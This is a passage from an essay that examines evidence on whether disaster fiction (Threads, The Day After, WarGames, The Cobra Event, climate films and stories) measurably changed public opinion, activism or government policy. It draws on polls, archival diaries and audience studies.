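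The official reaction to *Threads* is much harder to trace than the reaction to *The War Game*. The Home Office kept the BBC's press release in a file, which shows only that somebody there was paying attention. There is clearer evidence from the Labour opposition, whose leader, Neil Kinnock, wrote to Jackson the next morning that "the dangers of complacency are much greater than any risks of knowledge".

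### Members and polls before and after Threads

Most of CND's growth in the 1980s came before *Threads*. Kate Hudson, a former general secretary of CND, gives national membership as 4,267 in 1979, 75,000 in 1983, 90,000 in 1984 and more than 100,000 in 1985. An academic count gives about 9,000 members in 1980, 20,000 in 1981 and 50,000 in 1982. Together, these figures imply that CND gained about 30,000 members in 1982, 25,000 in 1983, 15,000 in 1984 and a little over 10,000 in 1985. Growth was slowing before the film and seems to have kept slowing after it. Annual totals can't rule out a few thousand recruits in the autumn of 1984, and other sources date the 100,000 mark slightly differently.

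Hudson attributes the growth to the decision to station American cruise missiles at two British bases. The largest march, on 22 October 1983, drew 400,000 people by her figure and about 300,000 by LSE's. The missiles began to arrive the following month, ten months before *Threads*. Viewers who wanted to stop the deployment had already missed the best opportunity, although protesters stayed at Greenham Common for years.

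Polls on unilateral disarmament are even less help in judging the film. Ipsos' *Nuclear weapons and disarmament* lists polls by the company MORI that asked whether Britain should get rid of its nuclear weapons even if other countries kept theirs. In December 1983, 26 percent said it should. In the next poll listed, from November 1986, 31 percent did. Between those two polls, the BBC showed *Threads* twice and *The War Game* once, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded. By May 1987 support had fallen to 24 percent.

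A rise of five points would mean little in any case. MORI's figure fell from 32 percent in March 1983 to 19 percent in May, after it changed the wording of its question. Rai's list of polls in *Bruce's Tribe* includes a similar jump between two Gallup polls, from 33 percent in August 1986 to 44 percent in September. Peace News quotes the political scientist Hugh Berrington, who collected these results, as warning that answers on nuclear weapons were "easily swayed by changes in wording". The same caution applies to the apparent rise in support for giving up the bomb, from 16 percent in 1964 to 38 percent in 1968, which readers might otherwise credit to *The War Game*.

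The British Social Attitudes survey found that support for Britain's nuclear deterrent fell around the time of *Threads*, from 77 percent in 1983 to 68 percent in 1985, according to a 1986 newspaper report summarized by the archive PrideNZ. But opposition to redistributing income also fell by nine points, from 37 to 28 percent. A film about nuclear war is unlikely to have changed people's minds about redistribution, so both changes probably reflect a general move to the left.

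The best British test of a nuclear film's effect on opinion concerns *The Day After*, which the commercial network ITV broadcast on 10 December 1983. MORI asked the public an identically worded question about unilateral disarmament on 8 and 9 December and again on 11 and 12 December. Support was 26 percent both times, while opposition went from 69 to 70 percent. The polls covered the whole public, so they could have missed a change among a small group of viewers, but they agree with the American surveys, which found no change in views on policy.

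Labour had adopted unilateral disarmament in 1982, two years before *Threads*, and lost the next two elections. In 1989 Kinnock, who had admired the film, persuaded the party to give up the policy.

### The later life of Threads

The BBC repeated *Threads* in August 1985, the day after it first broadcast *The War Game*, and did not show it again until 2003. It returned to television in October 2024 for its fortieth anniversary. In April 2025 Warp Films, a production company founded in Sheffield, announced that it would remake the story as a television series.

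Many people who saw *Threads* as children or teenagers still describe it as the most frightening thing they have ever watched, and broadcasters have called the date it first aired "the night the country didn't sleep". These memories are good evidence that the film left a lasting impression on some viewers. But they come mainly from people it affected strongly, and even fear that lasts for 40 years does not necessarily lead people to join a campaign.

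## Films and novels that reached heads of government

*The Day After* did not measurably change public opinion on nuclear policy, but it could still have changed policy by impressing the president. Surveys of the public would not detect such an effect. *Silent Spring* had reached President Kennedy before it was in bookshops. Effects on presidents should be easier to trace than effects on the public, because presidents and their aides leave dated diaries and memos.

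### Le Queux and the Secret Service Bureau

The oldest well-known case is *The Invasion of 1910*, a novel by William Le Queux that the *Daily Mail* serialized in 1906. In it, a German army lands in eastern England and marches on London. The newspaper's owner had Le Queux reroute the invaders through certain towns in the hope of selling more copies there. The prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, complained in Parliament that the story would inflame opinion abroad and alarm ignorant people at home.

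Le Queux had more success with lower-ranking officials. In *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909) he described thousands of German agents living in Britain, and insisted he had based the stories on fact. Readers wrote to him about suspicious foreigners, and he passed their letters to James Edmonds, an army officer he knew who ran the War Office's tiny counterespionage section.

In March 1909 Prime Minister H. H. Asquith had a committee investigate foreign espionage. The committee's papers show that Edmonds presented reports of this kind as evidence. One member, Lord Esher, was unimpressed by them, but the committee concluded that Germany had an extensive spy network in Britain and recommended a Secret Service Bureau. The bureau opened that October and later split into the agencies now known as MI5 and MI6.

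Britain had other reasons to want a secret service. It was in a naval arms race with Germany, the press was in a panic over German battleships that spring, and the Admiralty had hardly any agents in German ports. A similar bureau would probably have appeared within a few years anyway. But the secret network of waiters and barbers that Le Queux described did not exist, and historians of MI5 have found no trace of it. Germany had a handful of agents in Britain, who were mostly interested in the navy. The stories also encouraged a suspicion of German immigrants that turned violent during the First World War.

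### WarGames and computer security

In *WarGames*, a teenager unwittingly breaks into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and almost starts a nuclear war. The film opened on 3 June 1983. *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (Reagan Library, 1983), the White House log, records that he and his wife watched it at Camp David the following evening. Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters and a family friend of the Reagans, had arranged the screening.

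The journalist Fred Kaplan, who interviewed participants and used documents from the Reagan Library, is the main source for what happened next. Kaplan (2016) recounts in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* that Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress the next Wednesday to discuss arms talks. Reagan put down his index cards, retold the plot at length, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Reagan described that Wednesday's meetings in his *Diary Entry* for 8 June 1983 but did not mention the film, so the story depends on other people's memories.

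Vessey had given the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham could answer quickly because he knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he assumed that other countries could learn to do the same to American ones. He became the main author of NSDD-145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), which Reagan signed 15 months later. The directive describes government and private computer systems as "highly susceptible to interception". It made the NSA's director responsible for examining the government's systems and setting security standards for them.

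On 29 August 1983, less than three months after Reagan's question, a National Security Council staff member held the first meeting of a group rewriting President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, according to a file in the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The NSA had prepared a draft. A CIA official noted that the draft now covered computers as well, which greatly widened its scope, and that the NSA's role was controversial.

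Nobody in the file mentions a film. The dates fit Kaplan's account, but they would also fit an agency using the revision of an old directive to gain authority over computers. Reagan's question probably brought the subject to the attention of senior people sooner, but the content came from officials who had worried about the problem for years.

The film had drawn on the same experts. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could roam through a shared computer network. Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, visited Ware to ask whether their plot was plausible. He told them that some officers left a telephone line to the NORAD computer open so that they could work from home on weekends. Ware had also served on the NSA's scientific advisory board and was an old friend of Latham's. In effect, *WarGames*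 brought Ware's warning to the president 16 years after he gave it, and Latham, who already agreed with it, wrote the response.

Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to Reagan's directive because it gave a spy agency power over civilian computers, and Congress passed a law overriding that part. *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), testimony on the bill by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose. The president's interest had been enough to produce the directive. By then both sides agreed that computers needed protecting, but they were still arguing over who should do it.

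### What Reagan wrote about The Day After

Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before ABC broadcast it. In his *Diary Entry* for that day (1983), he called the film "powerfully done" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". People who credit the film with ending the arms race tend to omit the rest of the entry, where he wrote that he couldn't tell whether it would help the "anti nukes". His own reaction was "one of our having to do all we can to have a ..." and to see that there was never a nuclear war. He took the film as support for the policy he already had.

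On 18 November 1983, two days before *The Day After* was broadcast, Reagan wrote in his diary that the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda and that the administration would take it over by saying "it shows why we must keep on doing what we're doing." His staff had prepared for this. *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar's study based on the Reagan Library's files, describes a memo listing 26 possible responses to the film. The White House had been taking over its critics' arguments in this way since the spring of 1982, when an aide recommended that officials avoid deriding supporters of a nuclear freeze and instead present American strength as the way to prevent the war those people feared.

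Reagan did not mention *The Day After* in his diary entry for 20 November 1983, the day it was broadcast. Three days later, the first of the new American missiles arrived in West Germany as planned.

### The case for a Reagan reversal

Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union changed in the winter of 1983–84. In March 1983 he had called it an "evil empire". On 16 January 1984 he said in a speech that the two countries had "common interests and the foremost among them is to avoid war". The political scientist Beth Fischer called this change the "Reagan reversal" in a 1997 book. She argued that Mikhail Gorbachev could not have caused it, because he took power more than a year later. She looked for causes in the preceding autumn and counted *The Day After* among them. David Craig, whose book credits the film with helping to end the Cold War, relies on the same sequence of events.

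The best evidence for this view is in Reagan's memoir, *An American Life*. He wrote that the events described in a briefing on American plans for nuclear war resembled those in the ABC film, and that people at the Pentagon who thought such a war was winnable were crazy. He chose to make the comparison seven years after the film aired, which suggests that it had stayed with him and helped him picture what the planners' numbers meant.

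But several other things were influencing Reagan at the same time, and some of them had been doing so for years.

Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before he saw *The Day After*. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* reports that before he became president, his advisers had wondered whether he would order retaliation if Soviet missiles were on the way. In April 1982, a year and a half before he saw the film, he said publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", though people often quote this sentence as a sign that he had changed.

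The war-plan briefings may have affected Reagan more than any film. He received his first full one in February 1982. According to the outline, it included an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if there was no civil defense. Nobody knows how he reacted, but he did record his reaction to another briefing, on 18 November 1983, calling it "a most sobering experience". A Pentagon war game called Proud Prophet had also shocked senior officials in mid-1983. Vessey and the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, followed the standard plans for a crisis and ended up in a simulated war that killed half a billion people in the first exchanges. It isn't clear whether Weinberger told Reagan about it.

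In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. In *The 1983 War Scare*, Jones (2013) reports that Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled in 2009 that the Soviet reaction was on the president's mind during a trip to Asia that ended on 14 November. Two days after the trip, Reagan discussed a private channel to Moscow with Secretary of State George Shultz. In the same diary entry that dismissed *The Day After* as propaganda, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them America had no such intention, and that he and Shultz were assembling a small group of experts to help set up channels. He connected these plans in the entry with Soviet fear, not with the film.

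American intelligence remained divided over whether Soviet leaders really feared an American attack. In May 1984 CIA analysts judged that they did not believe war was imminent, but a presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the Soviets had expected an American first strike. Reagan made up his mind sooner, writing in June 1984 that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat" and that he wanted to discuss it face to face. In his memoir, quoted by the National Security Archive, he described his surprise at learning that many Soviet leaders were afraid of America. He could not have learned this from *The Day After*, which is set entirely in Kansas and Missouri and shows only what happens to Americans.

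### The route to the 1987 treaty

The best-known claim about *The Day After* is that seeing it changed Reagan's mind and led him to sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Reagan supposedly sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram saying the film had played a part. That story still circulates, although Meyer said in 2010 that it was a myth.

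Reagan proposed the treaty's central bargain on 18 November 1981, nearly two years before he saw *The Day After*, so the dates don't support crediting the film with the treaty. Under this "zero option", the United States would cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. In his *Diary Entry* for that day (1981), he wrote that the speech had gone down wonderfully everywhere except in Russia. The treaty followed in 1987, six years after the proposal and four years after the film.

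Someone who believes in the reversal could answer that the original offer was insincere. In an essay for Boston Review, the historian Lawrence Wittner quotes a senior arms control official who said that the administration had designed it to fail so that the new missiles could go ahead. Other officials denied this, but all of them connected the offer with antinuclear feeling in Europe, and Reagan later wrote that it came from "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe".

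Wittner's own explanation is pressure from the peace movement, which he thinks worked partly through allied governments and Congress. Allied governments feared their own voters, and Shultz warned Reagan at the end of 1982 that those governments couldn't keep accepting the missiles unless Washington was seriously negotiating. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted and demanded progress on arms control in return. Reagan's campaign strategists still considered fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability" in 1984.

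Wittner's account is well supported up to 1984, since it relies on what the officials who felt the pressure told him. It is less complete for 1987, when the freeze campaign had collapsed and Reagan faced no more elections. Maar also thinks the movement mattered, but he argues that Reagan took away its momentum in 1983 by proposing a missile defense. If Wittner is even partly right, *The Day After*, which his essay does not mention, was a small, late addition to pressure that had been building for three years.

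However strongly Reagan felt about nuclear war, the treaty also needed a willing Soviet leader. Reagan met Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985 and in Reykjavik in 1986, but the second meeting ended without an agreement, largely because Gorbachev insisted on limits to missile defense. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition for the intermediate-range missiles, telling his colleagues that this would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". The two men signed the treaty in Washington that December.

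*The Day After* may well have deepened a dread Reagan already had and so contributed a little to his speech of January 1984. Nobody can say how much, because he saw the film, received the briefing and heard about the Soviet alarm within about six weeks. The film was among the least important causes of the treaty.

### The Cobra Event and biodefense

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), a scientist tests an engineered virus on New Yorkers, who chew off their own lips and fingers before they die. At a private retreat in 1997, a molecular biologist urged President Clinton to read the novel, and Clinton began pushing it on friends, according to Crowley's *Germs*, a review of three *New York Times* reporters' book of the same name.

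Clinton confirmed that he had read Preston's novel. In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (Clinton, 1999), the two reporters asked how he had become interested in germ weapons. He mentioned the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, the Oklahoma City bombing, the old Soviet weapons programs and a panel of experts who had visited the White House. He also brought up the novel and said that the sources Preston listed "seemed fairly credible to me".

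More funding soon followed. In 1998 Congress increased the budget for chemical and biological preparedness by 39 percent, Clinton (1999) said in *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences*. He was about to ask for nearly $1.4 billion, more than twice what the government had spent two years before. In October 1998 he signed into law about $51 million for a national stockpile of vaccines and medicines. TIME reports that he and his staff moved so fast that they surprised some officials in Washington.

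But the program was older than the novel. The Marine Corps had created a unit for chemical and biological attacks in April 1996, and by July 1997 the administration was requesting another $48 million for the Pentagon's share of preparations for such attacks, according to Government Executive's *Deadly Strike* (1997). When the book came out, Salon (1997) noted that the Tokyo attack had already led to three years of study and many exercises in American cities.

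Accounts differ on how much the novel influenced Clinton. The Texas Observer (2001) summarizes the reporters' conclusion that it did more to interest him than prodding from the military did. Clinton himself gave it a smaller role, though a president has an obvious reason to credit experts over a thriller. He joked that he was relieved when the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg brought in the panel, because then nobody could think he was "just reading too many novels late at night". Lederberg had reportedly advised Preston on the plot as well. As with Ware and *WarGames*, some of the same people reached the president through both the fiction and official channels, which may have made their warnings seem more independent than they were.

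The novel was also misleading about the danger. C. J. Peters, a leading virus expert at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told MIT Technology Review there was "no way in hell" the virus would work (*Science-Fiction Policy*, 1998). The article also reports that the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo gas attack had tried at least nine biological attacks, all of which failed. Lederberg took the threat seriously but came to think the administration was exaggerating it. Draft pages of *Germs* in the Meselson Archive describe his worry that such talk could encourage terrorists to seek these weapons. In 2001, someone did carry out an attack, by sending anthrax through the mail. A stockpile of antibiotics was useful against that, so money spent partly because of an implausible story was not necessarily wasted.

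### Mission: Impossible and Biden's order on AI

The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) is an artificial intelligence called the Entity, which tricks a submarine into sinking itself in the opening scene. President Biden watched the film at Camp David that summer, according to his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who watched it with him. When Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, Reed told the Associated Press that if the president hadn't already been worried about AI, he would have found plenty to worry about in the film.

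Even by Reed's account, Biden was worried about AI before he saw the film. The White House had published principles for protecting people from automated systems in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Biden met AI researchers in June 2023. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in the United States, seven companies announced safety commitments negotiated with the White House, and officials said they were already working on an executive order. Reed also said that Biden had seen faked images of himself and that voice-cloning software had alarmed him. It is hard to find anything in the order that depended on the film.

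The order required companies training the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and gave federal agencies dozens of tasks. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The Commerce Department's institute for testing AI models survived with a new name and a different emphasis. A president can issue an order without persuading Congress or the public, which makes a single powerful viewer attractive to campaigners, but the next president can cancel it just as easily.

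### Willing leaders, prepared staff and forgotten films

Where policy did follow, the leader was already inclined to act. Clinton, by his own count, had been raising the subject of terrorist weapons with his staff for six years. Someone also had to turn the leader's interest into staff work, as Vessey did when he passed Reagan's question to Latham. And a relevant proposal or program already existed: Carter's old directive in 1983, the preparedness budget in 1998 and the draft order in 2023. These cases are small-scale examples of Kingdon's policy window, in which one leader's attention took the place of the public's.

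With *The Day After*, by contrast, Reagan did not ask his staff whether the film was accurate or what he should do about it. His staff were working on how to respond to it. Reagan had already proposed the zero option, but it needed Soviet agreement to become a treaty.

The known cases are also a highly selected sample. The White House log for the first days of June 1983 lists *Return of the Jedi* on Thursday, *The Star Chamber*, a thriller about judges who have criminals killed, on Friday, and *WarGames* on Saturday. *The Star Chamber* led to no criminal justice policy, so histories leave it out. The Reagans saw hundreds of films at Camp David, according to The Washington Times (2018). Estimating how often fiction influences policy would require counting all the alarming films and books that leaders have seen, and nobody has done so. Leaders and their aides also enjoy telling such stories.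 A British health secretary credited *Contagion* with influencing his vaccine policy, and officials have since said similar things about reading the scenario *AI 2027*.

A leader moved by fiction can't easily tell whether it is true, so it matters who checks it. Reagan was right to ask whether *WarGames* could really happen, but the answer came from a man whose agency stood to gain from a yes. In 1909 the check failed because the committee looking into German spies relied on Edmonds, who relied partly on letters from people who had been reading Le Queux.

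## Climate disaster films and documentaries

Films about climate change provide the best evidence on how long a fictional disaster affects its audience. Researchers have questioned the same viewers for up to 15 months after a screening, and an economist has studied purchases by people living near cinemas. Some of the films are documentaries, which helps to judge whether the effects fade because viewers know a story is invented.

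### The Day After Tomorrow

In Roland Emmerich's Hollywood film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down the ocean current that carries warm water into the North Atlantic. Tornadoes wreck Los Angeles, the sea floods Manhattan, and a new ice age begins across the northern hemisphere. In *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) estimate that 70 to 100 million people had seen the film by mid-September. Al Gore, the former American vice president, and many environmental activists hoped it would help their cause, but many climate scientists feared it would make global warming look absurd.

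Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change at Yale, arranged national surveys a week before the American release of the film *The Day After Tomorrow* and again three weeks and four months after it. In an essay of the same title, he reports that 83 percent of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who had not. Viewers were also more supportive of climate policy and more likely to say they would change their own behavior. The differences remained after he allowed for demographic and political factors, and he concludes that a film can have a social impact "at scale". His figures do not show how long the differences lasted.

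The film's national effect was limited because only about 10 percent of Americans saw it. Even if it caused the entire 11-point difference, it raised concern nationally by only about 1.1 points, too little for an ordinary poll of 1,000 people to detect. The effect was probably smaller, because viewers had chosen to see the film, and adjusting for age or party does not fully remove differences in interest.

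This self-selection was milder for *The Day After Tomorrow* than for most climate films, and the film reached many people who would never have gone to a lecture on the subject. In a British survey, only 5 percent of the audience said they came out of interest in films about climate or the environment, while 74 percent had liked the trailer. In Germany, where people could give several reasons, 36 percent mentioned the climate and 35 percent said they liked disaster movies.

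Public attention rose for about a month. Leiserowitz and Philip Hart collected traffic figures from six websites about global warming and found more visits from 10 days before the film's release to 19 days after it. Some organizations posted their pages about the film only on the release date, so they missed the first week or so of extra interest.

### More worried but less convinced

Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, questioned 301 cinemagoers in Norwich, England, just before and just after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, a small effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. About 26 percent of viewers became more concerned and 12 percent became less concerned. But viewers' average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their own lifetimes fell from 5.55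 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale.

The German study found a larger fall in belief. Reusswig and colleagues surveyed 1,118 people in six cities before and after they saw the film. The share who called climate change very probable fell from 41.8 to 25.7 percent. Most of those who changed their answer moved to "rather probable", and the share who thought climate change improbable rose only from about 9 to 11 percent. The study had no control group, but the film almost certainly caused the change, because the two surveys were only a few hours apart.

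The researchers had expected the opposite result. They speculate that before seeing the film, viewers thought of climate change as slow warming, melting ice and harm in distant countries, whereas the film showed sudden cold in New York. About 80 percent thought it exaggerated but had a sound scientific core, so they did not dismiss it as fantasy. However, they could not tell which parts were sound. A participant in Norwich complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started." Some of the viewers' doubts about the plot seem to have turned into doubts about climate change.

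It was reasonable to doubt the plot of *The Day After Tomorrow*. Scientists could not rule out a shutdown of the Atlantic current, but the wave that drowns Manhattan and the storms that freeze people almost instantly were impossible.

Concern about climate change differs from belief that it is probable, so a film can raise one while lowering the other. This may also explain why Leiserowitz found American viewers more convinced that climate change was real, while German viewers became less sure. More than 90 percent of the Germans already considered it at least rather probable before the film, so their belief had more room to fall than to rise.

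The plot also drew attention away from greenhouse gases, the cause governments could act on. When Lowe and colleagues asked viewers what had caused the sudden change in the film, 83 percent named fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic and only 30 percent named greenhouse gases.

In Norwich, fewer than 5 percent of viewers said there was no point in doing anything, and 44 percent said they would try to do more than they already did. A month later, 11 of the viewers took part in discussion groups and generally reported that their sense of urgency had faded. One participant said the film had led to more recycling at home. Another had wanted to do something but "didn't quite know what I could do."

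Viewers' doubts about climate change seem to have lasted longer than their sense of urgency. Four weeks after the German screenings, Reusswig and colleagues telephoned some of the viewers. Of the 99 who answered all three times, 48 called climate change very probable before the film, 30 right after it, and 33 a month later. The number calling it "rather improbable" rose from 4 to 7 to 11. These numbers are small, and the lack of a control group is a real weakness over a period as long as a month.

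### An Inconvenient Truth

The documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is built around Al Gore's illustrated lecture on climate change. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who believed that human activity was warming the earth rose from 41 percent in June 2006 to 50 percent in July, while the film was in cinemas. Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming?* (2007) reports a rise from 36 to 41 percent on Gallup's own measure over the year to March 2007.

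The film's viewers alone can't account for the nine-point rise in the Pew polls. It earned about $22.5 million in American cinemas from June to September, which at about $6.50 a ticket means about 3.5 million people saw it, or just over 1 percent of the population. If the film caused the rise, it must have done so mainly through news coverage and conversation, as seems to have happened with *The Day After*.

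Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied one group of moviegoers and one of students. After the film, both groups knew more about climate change, were more concerned about it, and were more willing to cut their emissions. Nolan asked about their behavior a month later, and according to a review in The Conversation, their greater willingness had not necessarily led to action.

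In *The Al Gore Effect*, the economist Grant Jacobsen (2011) studied purchases of carbon offsets rather than relying on what people said about themselves. Offsets are payments toward projects, such as wind farms or tree planting, that are meant to cancel out the buyer's emissions. Jacobsen obtained records of 12,902 offsets that one nonprofit seller, Carbonfund, had sold over 25 months, with the date of each sale and the buyer's zip code. The distributor of *An Inconvenient Truth* gave him a list of the 1,389 zip codes where cinemas had shown the film.

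Jacobsen compared areas within 10 miles of one of those cinemas with a control group of areas farther away. In June and July 2006, purchases in the nearby areas rose by about 50 percent relative to the control group. The two groups followed similar trends before the film opened and after it closed. The increase was also larger within five miles of a cinema than between five and ten miles away, as one would expect if the film caused it.

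By October the effect was close to zero. The offsets typically covered one year, so Jacobsen could also check for renewals. If people who had bought an offset because of the film had renewed it, purchases near cinemas should have risen again relative to other areas in June and July 2007, but they did not. He inferred this from totals for each area, without following individual customers. Carbonfund sent no reminder when an offset ran out, so some buyers may have forgotten to renew.

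Jacobsen's study is some of the best evidence that any film has led people to act, because it uses real payments by people who did not know they were being studied. But Jacobsen estimates that the film brought Carbonfund only 182 extra sales, worth about $16,150. Even if every other seller had the same increase, the offsets would have canceled out roughly one year of emissions from 5,500 American households.

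### The Age of Stupid

*The Age of Stupid* (2009) is a British film that combines fiction and documentary. Pete Postlethwaite plays an old man in the ruined world of 2055 who watches real footage from 2008 and asks why people did not save themselves when they could. The filmmakers said they wanted to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists.

For *Lights, camera … action?* (2011), Howell questioned 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema before and after they watched *The Age of Stupid*, and 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later. Immediately after the film, the share who felt motivated to do something about climate change rose from 90 to 96 percent. The share who thought they could do something to stop it getting worse rose from 86 to 94 percent, a gain in efficacy that studies of *The Day After* did not find. The film may have helped by including people who take action, such as a couple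 who decide not to fly on holiday. Both gains had disappeared by the follow-up.

Before the film began, 82 percent of these viewers were "very concerned" about climate change, and 62 percent had given money in the past year to a group campaigning on it, which left little room for change. Howell writes that the film was largely "preaching to the converted", so her results can't show how it would have affected an indifferent audience.

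In *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications on individuals' attitudes*, Howell (2014) surveyed the same people again about 15 months after the screening, and 104 of them completed this fourth questionnaire. Their motivation and efficacy were about the same as before the film. In the earlier follow-up, 20 people had said that because of the film they would not fly for their 2009 holidays. Nine of them flew and 11 did not, almost exactly what Howell would have expected if their intentions had made no difference. People who had other reasons for deciding not to fly were more likely to keep to that decision.

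Howell also found that viewers were poor judges of how the film had affected them. For most of the habits she asked about, such as composting or washing clothes at a low temperature, a larger share of viewers credited the film after 15 months than after 10 weeks. But many of those people had said in the earlier survey that they already did these things for other reasons. She suspects they came to attribute old habits to the film.

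### Climate fiction in print

All these audiences chose what to watch, so a randomized experiment is a useful check. *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) reports the first one on climate fiction. Americans who were concerned or cautious about climate change were randomly assigned to read one of three short stories. Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter" is set in a drought-stricken future, and Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment" is a realistic story about people in the present who avoid the subject of climate change. The control group read a story by David Foster Wallace.

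Both climate stories made readers more worried and more likely to expect droughts, poverty and refugees. In *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson describes the effects as small to medium. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* adds that they depended partly on narrative transportation, the absorption of a reader's attention, feelings and imagery in a story. The effects differed little between the story that envisioned disaster and the one that did not. After a month, the researchers found no statistically significant effect, though effects too small for the experiment to detect may have remained.

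Schneider-Mayerson's other research raises a different worry about what readers take from such stories. In a survey of 161 readers of climate novels, a Texas teacher said that Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* had made her reconsider her priorities, and that she had started using recyclable shopping bags. Bacigalupi wrote *The Water Knife* partly to create sympathy for people fleeing drought, but one reader, who called himself very liberal, said he was frightened of what people without clean water might do to him to get his.

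### Don't Look Up

In the satire *Don't Look Up* (2021), a comet heading for Earth stands in for climate change, and politicians and the media refuse to take it seriously. The film set a Netflix record with about 150 million viewing hours in a single week.

For *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, Merry and Payne surveyed a representative sample of 2,045 Americans in April and May 2022, four to five months after the film's debut. They compared viewers with nonviewers on concern, motivation and support for climate policy, and examined whether absorption in the film predicted those attitudes. Self-selection is a problem here too, and viewers who already cared about the climate may have become more absorbed in the film.

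The film may also have reduced some viewers' support for climate action. In *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, Marshall and Lu report on a survey with more than 2,700 responses by Potential Energy, which promotes climate action. Among people who watched the film, support for immediate government action was 1 percent higher for Democrats and 9 percent higher for independents, but 15 percent lower for Republicans. The last figure is uncertain because relatively few Republicans in a survey of that size will have seen the film. If it is roughly right, an average across all viewers would hide the film's largest effect. Jacobsen found no such pattern for Gore's documentary, which seems to have increased offset purchases at least as much in conservative areas as in liberal ones.

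### How quickly the effects faded

The studies measured different things, so the sizes of their effects are not comparable, but their timing is.

| Work and study | Measure | First effect | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After Tomorrow*, United States (Leiserowitz) | Visits to websites about global warming | Rose from 10 days before release | Rise over 19 days after release |
| *The Day After Tomorrow*, Germany (Reusswig and colleagues) | Viewers calling climate change very probable, out of 99 | Fell from 48 to 30 | 33 after four weeks |
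| *An Inconvenient Truth* (Jacobsen) | Offset purchases near cinemas | Up about 50 percent for two months | Near zero by the fifth month; no sign of renewals after a year |
| *The Age of Stupid* (Howell) | Viewers who thought they could do something, among the 104 who stayed in the study | Rose from 89 to 94 percent | 88 percent after 10 to 14 weeks; 87 percent after 15 months |
| Two short stories (Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues) | Worry and beliefs about climate change | Small to medium rise | Not statistically significant after one month |

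Every gain campaigners would want was gone or too small to detect within about five months, usually much sooner. The effect of Gore's documentary didn't last either, so viewers knowing that a disaster was made up can't fully explain the fading. Psychologists have several explanations, including that frightened viewers have no way to act.

### Living through extreme weather

It would be unfair to expect these films to change minds permanently, since real disasters may not do so either. Lowe and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe public concern about the climate as moderate and say that it can rise temporarily after people experience extreme weather or after government speeches, news coverage and major films. Howell cites research by Trumbo and Shanahan, who found that concern about climate change rose with dramatic news coverage and faded once the coverage stopped.

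Gallup's figures also suggest that a real catastrophe does not necessarily mobilize the public. Its reading of 36 percent came less than seven months after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. A year later, the figure was five points higher.

*Experience-based and Description-based Perceptions of Long-term Risk* attributes people's lack of alarm about climate change to its being abstract and delayed. Even a family whose house floods may blame blocked drains, the local council or bad luck rather than climate change. A film can make the cause explicit, although Emmerich's mostly failed to do so.

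Flooded families, however, have repairs, insurance claims and neighbors in the same position to remind them of the disaster, while filmgoers return to undamaged houses. One man in the Norwich discussions said he had driven too fast until he had a very bad crash, and he thought it would take something equally drastic to change people's behavior. None of these researchers put the same questions to flood victims and filmgoers, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that real disasters also commonly raise concern for a few months, and that the short-lived effect of films is not unusual.

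### Effects that surveys of viewers could miss

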